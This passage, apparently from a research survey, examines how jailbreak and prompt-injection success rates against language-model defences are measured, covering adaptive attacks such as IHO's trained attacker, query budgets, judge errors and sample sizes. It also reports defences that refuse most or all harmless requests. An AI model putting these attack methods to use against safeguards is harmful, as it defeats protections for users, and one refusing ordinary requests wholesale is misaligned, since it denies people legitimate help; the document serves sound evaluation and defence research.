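Anthropic used another definition of success in its 2025 tests of constitutional classifiers, which are filters on a model's input and output. It trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. To win the main prize, participants needed a universal jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to all ten of a set of forbidden questions. This requirement makes the attacker's effort part of the definition, since a method that works on every question saves an attacker from starting again each time. None of the 183 participants found one in an estimated 3,000 total hours of attempts. Anthropic then opened a later version, which refused fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week. Four participants passed all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak.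 Both the filter and the attackers had changed, so it is unclear which change mattered.

### Success rate as a function of budget

Both sides can get their answer from one graph if evaluators plot the success rate against the budget. Let $W_S(b)$ be the highest success rate against system $S$ that an attacker can reach at a cost of at most $b$:

$$W_S(b)=\max_{a\in A,\ \mathrm{cost}(a)\le b}\mathrm{ASR}(a,S).$$

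The curve $W_S(b)$ never falls as $b$ grows. Someone who assumes a well-funded attacker reads it at large $b$, while a provider who can enforce a limit of 50 queries reads it at $b=50$. An experiment measures the curve for one attack, and that curve lies on or below $W_S(b)$ at every budget. The measured number of queries needed to break a defence can therefore only fall as attacks improve.

The AgentDojo results give two points on such a curve for each defence. Nasr and colleagues report the share of scenarios the search solved within 800 queries and the median number of queries for those it solved. Half the solved scenarios took no more than the median, so half the final success rate is roughly the share of all scenarios solved within that many queries. The table shows this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the share of ordinary tasks the model still completed.

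| Defence | Median queries when the search succeeded | Share of all scenarios solved by then | Share solved within 800 queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 50% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 21 | 47% | 94% | 72% |
| MELON | 20 | 45% | 89% | 58% |
| Protect AI | 30 | 45% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 46 | 36% | 71% | 39% |

Even if a provider used MELON and closed accounts after 20 queries, attacks would still succeed in about 45% of these scenarios. PIGuard does best on both measures, since the search took longer and succeeded in fewer scenarios, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt the filters would keep even their small advantages if developers tuned them to block fewer legitimate inputs.

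The median alone can mislead because it leaves out the failures. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the median was 73.5 queries, but the search solved only 47% of scenarios. If the failures are counted, the median is more than 800 queries.

When an attack consists of independent samples, one experiment yields the whole curve. If a team draws $m$ responses for a goal and $k$ of them succeed, the chance that $n$ of those responses, chosen at random, include at least one success is

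$$1-\binom{m-k}{n}\Big/\binom{m}{n}.$$

Limbach and colleagues use this formula to estimate success at smaller budgets. With four successes in 512 responses, an attacker limited to 100 attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula doesn't suit PAIR or a genetic search, because their later attempts build on earlier ones.

An attacker's success rate can rise with more attempts even if it learns nothing from them. In the agent benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, attacker models succeeded in 0–1% of cases when only their first attempt counted, and in 8.3–19.0% when they had 15 rounds and could learn from the replies. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 14% of the time. To measure what learning adds, an experimenter would need to give a non-learning attacker the same 15 attempts. Testing with only one attacker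 model can also miss many successful attacks. In the same benchmark, three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone.

Query counts leave out some of an attacker's effort. People needed fewer queries than the automated search on the 29 shared scenarios, but they take far longer to write each one. Counting only queries to the target also leaves out practice on other models, and a query limit gives less protection when attackers can practise this way. Limbach and colleagues trained an attacker on Qwen2.5 32B, an open model they could query freely, then used it on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model. It succeeded on 92.5% of goals with 128 attempts per goal.

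### Fixed-attack tables in 2026

Papers still compare defences by running the same list of attacks on each. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a September 2026 survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues, tested 16 defences with nine attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, on 50 AdvBench goals. Prompt Guard had an average ASR of 0%, the best result in the table. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had reached an ASR of 94% against PromptGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

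The two experiments differ too much to conclude that a static test missed what an adaptive attack found. Mia and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, while Nasr and colleagues tested prompt injections hidden in tool results. They may also have used different versions of the filter.

Mia and colleagues also sent each defended system 250 harmless prompts, and the one with Prompt Guard refused all of them. A system that refuses everything has an ASR of 0% under any attack. In the AgentDojo tests, PromptGuard left the share of ordinary tasks completed almost unchanged, at 72% compared with 74%. Because one filter blocked every request and the other barely interfered, the gap between 0% and 94% doesn't show how much adapting an attack helps. Measuring that would require running both kinds of attack on the same configuration, at a setting that lets ordinary requests through.

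RPO and JBShield allow a closer comparison, since both studies of each defence used jailbreaks.

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B (Mia and colleagues) | Average ASR over nine attacks | Highest ASR for one attack | Harmless requests refused | Later or stronger attack elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 76% | 8% | – |
| RPO | 10% | 64% | 57% | 98% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| JBShield | 4% | 20% | 88% | 47 of 100 goals (*Revisiting JBShield*) |
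| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% | Not comparable |

The goals, and in JBShield's case the model version, still differ. But part of RPO's problem is visible without any new attack. AutoDAN alone succeeded on 64% of the 50 goals, so the worst-case success rate on those goals is at least 64%, far above the 10% average across attacks. Averaging makes a defence look better whenever the list includes attacks that hardly work, such as GCG, which scored 0% here even against the undefended model.

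Mia and colleagues warn against choosing a defence by its attack success rate. They argue for judging each one by what it adds to the model's own safety training, and by how much it increases refusals, reduces quality and takes extra time. They also call for more research on attackers who adapt.

### Is a standard strong attack within reach?

Fixed lists of attacks are appealing largely because teams don't have to invent their own. AutoAttack gave teams testing image classifiers a ready-made attack that was strong enough to be worth running. Limbach and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). IHO needs only the target's replies, so it can treat a model and its filters as a single black box.

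IHO trains an attacker model to write short prompts. The attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, and so needs no handwritten instructions about persuasion. The aim is to maximise the expected harmfulness of the reply,

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[h(g_i,S(p_i))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the attacker's weights, $p_i$ is the prompt it writes for goal $g_i$, $S(p_i)$ is the target's reply and $h$ is a judge's score from 0 to 1. The expectation averages over the randomness in both the prompt and the reply. GCG's objective, by contrast, rewards only the opening of the reply.

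The attacker cannot follow a gradient through the target, so it learns from comparisons. In each cycle it writes many prompts, the target answers them and the judge scores the answers. IHO then pairs a high-scoring prompt $p^+$ with a low-scoring one $p^-$ for the same goal and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\Big]\Big),$$

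averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(p)$ is the probability that the attacker writes $p$, $\pi_0(p)$ is the same probability before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the attacker near its starting point. The loss falls as the successful prompt becomes more likely and the failed one less likely. The next cycle starts from the improved attacker.

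Limbach and colleagues compared IHO with other attacks on Llama 3 8B, with a limit of 512 replies per goal. They added three defences in turn: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT) and continuous adversarial training (CAT). The last two train a model to resist disturbances to its internal states or embeddings. Jailbreak-R1 is an earlier attack that also trains its attacker model. These are the success rates on the 60 goals used to train IHO:

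| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | LAT | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| PAIR | 33% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 72% | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| IHO | 73% | 62% | 55% | 57% |

The measured benefit of circuit breakers depends heavily on the attack. The defence removes 53 points under GCG but only 11 under IHO. Jailbreak-R1 and IHO are almost equally strong against the undefended model, so a team that chose its attack by that measure could have picked either. With Jailbreak-R1, it would have reported a reduction of 59 points.

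On 40 goals left out of training, IHO succeeded 72% of the time against circuit breakers, and no other attack exceeded 25%. The 512 attempts on these goals do not include IHO's earlier training against the same model on the other 60. Leaving out that training is fair for an attacker who can spread it across many goals, but less fair for one with a single question.

IHO also did well against filters. Against circuit breakers combined with an external filter, it succeeded on 35% of the training goals, while no other attack exceeded 13%. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, whose provider adds an undisclosed filter, an IHO attacker trained directly on the system succeeded on 85% of goals and Jailbreak-R1 on 22.5%. All these rates come from an automated judge of the same kind that guided the training. Human checks lowered them, most of all for circuit breakers, but IHO still outperformed the attack it was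 built on.

In another respect, IHO falls short of what Nasr and colleagues ask for. Limbach and colleagues call it "adapting", not adaptive, because it responds to the defended system's behaviour without using any knowledge of its design. It is a much stronger re-run attack. The MELON results suggest that such an attack can achieve a great deal, but that knowledge of the design can still help. IHO's 62% against circuit breakers is well below the 100% that Nasr and colleagues report, though the goals, judges and budgets differ.

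A reusable attack also has to work on unfamiliar defences. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, optimised a separate attack string for each of several defences and tried every string on all of them. The string made for a defence was usually the most effective against it. IHO's trained attackers transfer well between models of similar robustness, but one trained on a weak model does badly on a strong one, and vice versa. Both results are evidence against relying on a standard set of prompts or a single ready-trained attacker, though a standard search procedure may still be suitable if evaluators run it afresh on each defence.

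*ECHO* (2026), published in October, describes another attack that optimises the harmfulness of the reply and needs only the target's text output. On AdvBench goals, its success rate by HarmBench's measure was 75–89% across five open models, and no competing attack exceeded 65%. Two separate methods have dropped GCG's objective and improved on older attacks, so a better default seems achievable.

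It is still uncertain how far such a default would generalise. IHO was tested against defences that use further training or external filters, but not against those that randomly alter the prompt or read the model's hidden states. JBShield reads hidden states, and *Revisiting JBShield* failed to break it with ordinary GCG, succeeding only with a new objective. A standard attack could also lose its value once developers train against it, as happened when R2D2 was trained against GCG. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any of their attacks as a target for defences.

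## How judges, attempts and sample sizes change the success rate

A stronger attack raises the measured success rate on a defended model, but so do a more lenient judge and more attempts. A before-and-after test can therefore show or hide a gain for reasons unrelated to how well the model resists attack.

### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory from the social sciences to determine when two ASRs can be meaningfully compared. They treat each ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a goal drawn from some population of goals, under stated conditions and a stated definition of success. The comparison that matters is between these probabilities, and the researchers give two conditions that together make it valid.

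The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that the two probabilities are worth comparing. Their example of a failure is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients would not fix this. The second is measurement validity, meaning that each ASR measures its probability without systematic bias.

A defence test is coherent only if the goals, the definition of success, the sampling settings and the number of attempts stay the same when the defence is added. A replay test does not meet this condition if the claim is about attackers in general, because it searches for attack prompts only on the undefended system and then reuses them on the defended one.

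Whatever judge it uses, a test can be invalid if some of its goals are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks, which had reported success rates of 31% to 52% with no attack, depending on the model. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. If a third of a test's goals are harmless, a defence can lower the ASR by up to 33 percentage points just by refusing them.

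### How judge errors distort a gain

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A false positive is a response that the judge counts as a success and the experts do not, and a false negative is the reverse. If a judge catches a share TPR of real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures, then a true success rate of $\alpha$ reads, on average, as

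$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to a defence that cuts the true ASR from 90% to 10%.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives | True 90% reads as | True 10% reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 88% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 83% | 18% |
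| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 81% | 33% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 36% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 82% | 21% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 86% | 20% |

For Llama-3-70B, the most accurate of the six judges, a true success rate of 10% would be measured as $0.945\times0.10+0.116\times0.90=0.199$, and more than half of the reported successes would be mistakes. False positives matter most when a defence works well, because nearly all the responses are then failures that the judge could count as successes.

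If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems, subtracting one reading from the other gives

$$\text{reported gain}=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\times\text{true gain}.$$

Constant error rates therefore make the measured gain smaller than the true one. The true 80-point gain would be measured as 66 points with Llama-3-70B and 21 with the list of refusal phrases. Llama Guard would give a similar 24 points for the opposite reason, because it misses most of the successful attacks on the undefended model.

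Inverting the formula with these error rates does not reliably correct a published ASR, because a judge's error rate depends on the mix of responses it grades. The JailbreakBench leaderboard uses the Llama-3-70B judge. With 11.6% false positives, even a perfect defence should show about 12 successful attacks on 100 goals, yet many entries are 0%. This is probably because the 300 cases used to test the judge included many difficult ones, among them 100 harmless exchanges chosen to resemble harmful ones, while most failed attacks end in a plain refusal that any judge can recognise. An evaluator therefore has to measure the judge's error rate on responses from the test in question.

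Judges disagree far more when plain refusals are excluded. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 responses that contained no refusal phrase, labelled each by whether it gave a complete, relevant answer, and ran eight existing judging methods on them. The methods were between 29% and 81% accurate and caught between 0% and 99% of the real successes. Going by the published percentages, 73 of the responses (22%) were real successes. A method built on Llama Guard counted none of the 330 as successes, which would make the ASR 0%, yet it was 78% accurate. The method from another benchmark, JailbreakRadar, counted about 305 as successes, for an ASR of 92%. Huang and colleagues' own judge was 97% accurate, but they had devised both the test set and the definition of success.

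### Two judges, one set of attacks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the judge matters for complete attacks. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 AdvBench requests. Their judges were a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the model Qwen3-30B following the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that asks whether a response is specific and convincing as well as whether it refuses. These are some of their results on Vicuna 7B:

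| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| PAIR | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| Translation into less common languages | 100% | 80% | 6% |

Across all three models, the translation attack had a success rate of 96.0% when judged by the phrase list, the highest of the eight attacks, and 2.7% when judged by Qwen3-30B, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

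Which of the other two judges is stricter depends on the attack. The classifier scored the translation attack much higher than Qwen3-30B did, but it counted no successes for DeepInception, which nests the request inside a story, while Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150. Nguyen and colleagues did not check either judge against human labels, so it is unclear which one is right. PAIR and one other attack also used Qwen3-30B during their search, which may have favoured them in the final scoring.

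Some disagreements are about what should count as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partially successful jailbreak as a success, while Huang and colleagues require a complete answer. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven models and used a language-model judge to label each response as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The overall ASR was 29.1% if partly harmful responses counted as successes and 2.6% if they did not. A defence that turned every full answer into a partial one would therefore reduce the second rate to zero without changing the first.

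### When the defence changes the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are the same for both systems, they only shrink the reported gain. If they differ, the reported gain can be any size or even have the wrong sign. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures on the first system, and catches 90% and wrongly accepts 30% on the second. Equal accuracy doesn't prevent this gap, because accuracy combines missed successes, which lower the measured ASR, with wrongly accepted failures, which raise it.

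Defences can easily cause such a difference because many of them change what the model writes. A model behind SmoothLLM may reply that the altered prompt makes no sense, and one with circuit breakers may begin to comply and then produce nonsense. A judge that looks for refusal phrases will count both replies as successful attacks, and a language-model judge may count the second because it contains words related to the request. False positives therefore rise when the defence works. Another defence might make the model hedge or add warnings, so that the judge classifies successful attacks as refusals.

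Two invented cases show how large the effect can be. In both, the true attack success rate (ASR) on the undefended model is 40%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the successful attacks on that model but mislabels 5% of the failed ones as successes.

| | True ASR with defence | Successes caught | Failures accepted | Measured ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence garbles failed responses | 10% | 90% | 30% | 39% → 36% |
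| Defence adds warnings to harmful answers | 40% | 45% | 5% | 39% → 21% |

The first defence prevents three quarters of the successful attacks and appears almost worthless. The second prevents none and appears to remove nearly half.

Evidence that errors vary in this way is easier to find for models and attacks than for defences. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose two judges often misclassified a safe response typical of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same team's results, one judge gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ASR of 40% and Claude Haiku 24%, while another reversed the order, giving them 36% and 64%.

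*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a larger audit, covering five attacks on four open models. People rated 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges from the literature were on average only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. The audit excluded every response that the first judge had not labelled harmful, and most of those were presumably obvious refusals, so these results do not show that the four judges would be close to chance in a normal test.

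The audit corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that people also consider harmful. In the earlier example with Llama-3-70B, 9.45 of every 19.89 accepted responses were actually harmful, so the precision is 47.5% and the corrected ASR is 9.45%. This is slightly below the true 10% because the method cannot recover successes that the judge missed. In a defence test, precision has to be measured separately for each system, using labelled responses from that system. With 100 goals and one response per goal from each of the two systems, people could read all 200 responses.

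### What more attempts do to a gain

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A success probability of 1% becomes about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, with no improvement in the attack. The number of attempts also changes how good a defence looks. Suppose a defence cuts the success probability of every attempt from 10% to 1%:

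| Attempts per goal | ASR without defence | ASR with defence | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 56 |
| 25 | 93% | 22% | 71 |
| 90 | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| 400 | 100% | 98% | 2 |

All five rows describe the same defence. A team that wanted to show a large gain would do best with about 25 attempts, and one that wanted to discredit the defence could use 400. Both numbers would be accurate, but both teams would leave out information that a reader needs. The comparison is also invalid if the two systems receive different numbers of attempts.

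Chouldechova and colleagues found this fault in a published comparison. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies how the model samples its words, reported an ASR of 89% for the attack and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per goal and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG produced only one. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

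The same average success probability can produce very different ASRs over many attempts. An average of 20% could mean that 20 goals in 100 always succeed and 80 never do, in which case the ASR stays at 20% however many attempts are made. It could also mean that every goal succeeds on a fifth of attempts, in which case practically all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the sampling temperature of Llama 2 models. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the ASR for the best of 49 responses rose because more goals had gone from no chance of success to a small one.

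A randomised defence such as SmoothLLM could also cause the same prompt to get different responses when repeated, even at temperature 0. A test with one response per goal would miss any successes that the attacker could get by asking again.

Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of goals using five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% using one response. When they cut the rewording attack to one search of up to five rounds and let DeepInception ask for five responses, the rates became 16% and 66%. The rewording attack lost both searches and responses, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. They also ran each version only once and do not claim statistical significance.

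### Repeating the request without an attack

Repeating a harmful request can succeed without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under the phrase list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. In a similar experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each unchanged request from the same model at a temperature of 2.0, and the ASR reached 83%. They took the requests from an earlier study, in which the best jailbreak reached 88% under a different judge.

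An attack that uses 50 attempts should therefore be compared with sending the unchanged request 50 times, as well as once. A defence test needs this baseline both with and without the defence. If the defence lowers the ASR of the attack and of the repeated plain request by the same amount, it may have made the model refuse more reliably in general, with no specific effect on jailbreaks.

Judge errors also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failures, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in $K$ failed attempts is $1-(1-f)^K$. With $f=1\%$ and 50 attempts, 39.5% of goals would count as reached even if the model never gave a harmful answer. This curve has the same shape as the one for real successes, so plotting the ASR against the number of attempts cannot distinguish a weak defence from an inaccurate judge. *A Coin Flip for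 Safety* found that such mistakes especially inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per goal. It recommends collecting several accepted responses for each goal. Another remedy is to read the accepted response for each goal, which takes little work because there is only one for each goal counted as reached.

### Averages over several attacks

A team that runs several attacks has to combine their results. Suppose three attacks on 100 goals each reach 20, with no overlap. The average ASR is 20%, but an attacker who can use all three reaches 60 goals. If the three had reached the same 20 goals, the average would also be 20% and the combined figure would be 20%. In general, for attacks with success rates $r_1,\dots,r_m$, the share of goals that at least one attack reaches lies in the range

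$$\max_i r_i\ \le\ r_{\text{any}}\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i r_i\Big).$$

The choice between averaging the attacks' success rates and counting the goals reached by any attack matters most when a defence changes how much the attacks' successes overlap. Suppose three attacks all reach the same 60 of 100 goals on the undefended model, and each reaches a different 20 of those 60 on the defended one. The average falls from 60% to 20%, but an attacker who uses all three methods still reaches all 60. The defence has protected none of those goals and has only made the attacker try more than one method.

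Published averages can sometimes be used to bound the share of goals that at least one attack achieved. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, the nine success rates against RPO average 10%, so they must add up to about 90%. AutoDAN alone achieved 64% of the goals, so the attacks together achieved between 64% and about 90%. Narrowing that range would require the results for each goal.

The mean ASR also depends on which methods it includes. Nguyen and colleagues' mean ASR over eight attacks was 68.3% with the phrase list, and 62.1% when they included the unmodified requests as a ninth method.

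### How many goals are enough

Even with a perfect judge, 50 goals are only a sample. If an attack's true success rate over all goals of this kind is $q$, the chance that it fails on all $n$ goals in a test is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound after zero successes,

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

An ASR of 0% on 50 goals is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. The upper bound is 14% for 20 goals and 3% for 100. These bounds account for chance in the choice of goals, but not for the possibility of a stronger attack.

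When there are some successes, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the input, uses for its success rates:

$$\frac{\hat q+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96,$$

where $\hat q$ is the measured rate. Ten successes in 50 goals give an interval from 11% to 33%. The audit also applies this kind of reasoning to defences that claim a guarantee from a vote over altered copies of a prompt. Even if all five copies in a vote agree, the two-sided 95% interval for the underlying share of agreement extends below one half. At least six unanimous copies are needed to exclude that.

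Defence tests have an advantage here, because researchers can use the same goals on both systems. Goals differ greatly in difficulty, and a paired comparison removes that variation by looking only at the goals whose result changed. Suppose an attack reaches 25 of 50 goals without the defence and 15 with it. These totals could arise in different ways:

| Goals on which the attack succeeds | Case A | Case B |
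|---|---|---|
| On both systems | 13 | 5 |
| Only without the defence | 12 | 20 |
| Only with the defence | 2 | 10 |
| On neither | 23 | 15 |

In both cases, a standard test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a probability of about 4% that a difference this large would arise if the defence did nothing. The paired test gives the probability that the goals whose result changed would split so unevenly by chance. That probability is 1.3% in case A, where they split 12 to 2, and 10% in case B, where they split 20 to 10. The difference in case B could be little more than the variation between two runs of an unreliable attack.

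Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only 50% and 30%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the result for each goal. They also recommend repeating the whole attack to see how much the result varies between runs. A hundred responses from one run do not replace a second run, since they all depend on the same search.

### Paraphrasing on two models

Niloy and Rahaman's test of paraphrasing shows how a result can pass the statistical check and still be doubtful. They applied the defence to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and each model reworded the prompts it received. Of the 20 fixed attack prompts, ten disguised the request with codes or unusual spelling and ten used role-play. The ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral.

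On Mistral, successes rose from 10 to 12, a change Niloy and Rahaman themselves consider too small to support a strong claim. On Llama 3.1, successes fell from 9 to 1. Niloy and Rahaman do not report which prompts changed, but only two splits can produce those totals. Either 8 prompts stopped succeeding and none started, or 9 stopped and 1 started. The paired test gives probabilities of 0.8% and 2.1% respectively, so chance is an unlikely explanation in either case.

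The study's keyword judge counted a response as a success if it had at least 50 characters and contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The list used straight apostrophes, but some models write curly ones, so the judge counted refusals such as "I can’t help with that" as successes when they were long enough. In the main experiment, at least 49 of the 102 successes recorded on Llama 3.1 were refusals of this kind. Removing them lowers that model's attack success rate from 40.8% to about 21%, close to the 18.4% reported by the language-model judge. An apparent gap between Llama 3.1 and the older Llama 3 disappeared under the language-model judge.

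Niloy and Rahaman scored the defences with the phrase list alone, and they call those results provisional. Some of the nine successes on undefended Llama 3.1 may have been refusals that the list missed. If paraphrasing led the model to word its refusals differently, part of the 40-point gain would come from the phrase list matching them. The experiment suggests that a defence tested on one model needs a new test on the next, but someone would first have to rescore the saved responses with a better judge.

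### Refusals of harmless requests

In tests by Mia and colleagues, Prompt Guard had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, but the system also refused every harmless request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) write in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A defence test therefore also needs to measure the share of harmless requests that the system refuses with and without the defence.

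The harmless requests should be hard to tell from the harmful ones, as in JailbreakBench's matched pairs. For example, JailbreakBench pairs a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request for a description of businesses that have misused donations. A filter that reacts to keywords would probably block both. Without a defence, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests. Chao and colleagues describe this test as a quick check for overly cautious systems, not a replacement for a fuller test of usefulness.

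This measurement also needs a reasonably large sample. Niloy and Rahaman tried three of their defences on ten harmless prompts, and the defences blocked none of them. By the formula above, the true block rate could still be as high as 26%. They did not measure this rate for their most effective defence, a system prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests.

One way to read the two rates together is to compare the defence with random refusal. Suppose a system tosses a weighted coin for every request, harmful or harmless, and refuses a share $r$ of those it would otherwise have answered. With one attempt per goal, its ASR falls from $A$ to

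$$A(1-r).$$

A defence that halves the ASR and also halves the share of harmless requests answered has done no better than the coin.

The figures from Mia and colleagues allow a rough version of this check. Without a defence, their model answered 92% of harmless requests and the average ASR was 34%. With JBShield it answered 12%, about 13% as many. Randomly refusing requests to produce the same drop would lower the ASR to 4.4%, and JBShield's measured average was 4%. Its low ASR in that configuration is therefore not evidence that it could tell attacks from harmless requests. RPO does somewhat better, with a measured ASR of 10% compared with 16% for random refusal.

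Testing only with plainly worded harmless requests can miss over-refusal triggered by a jailbreak's format. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 264 requests, first as written and then transformed by jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but for three systems it fell. The researchers list several possible reasons for the fall, including real robustness, failure to understand the transformed prompt, errors by the automatic judges, and a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak formats would help identify this last cause, because a system that reacts only to the format would refuse them too.
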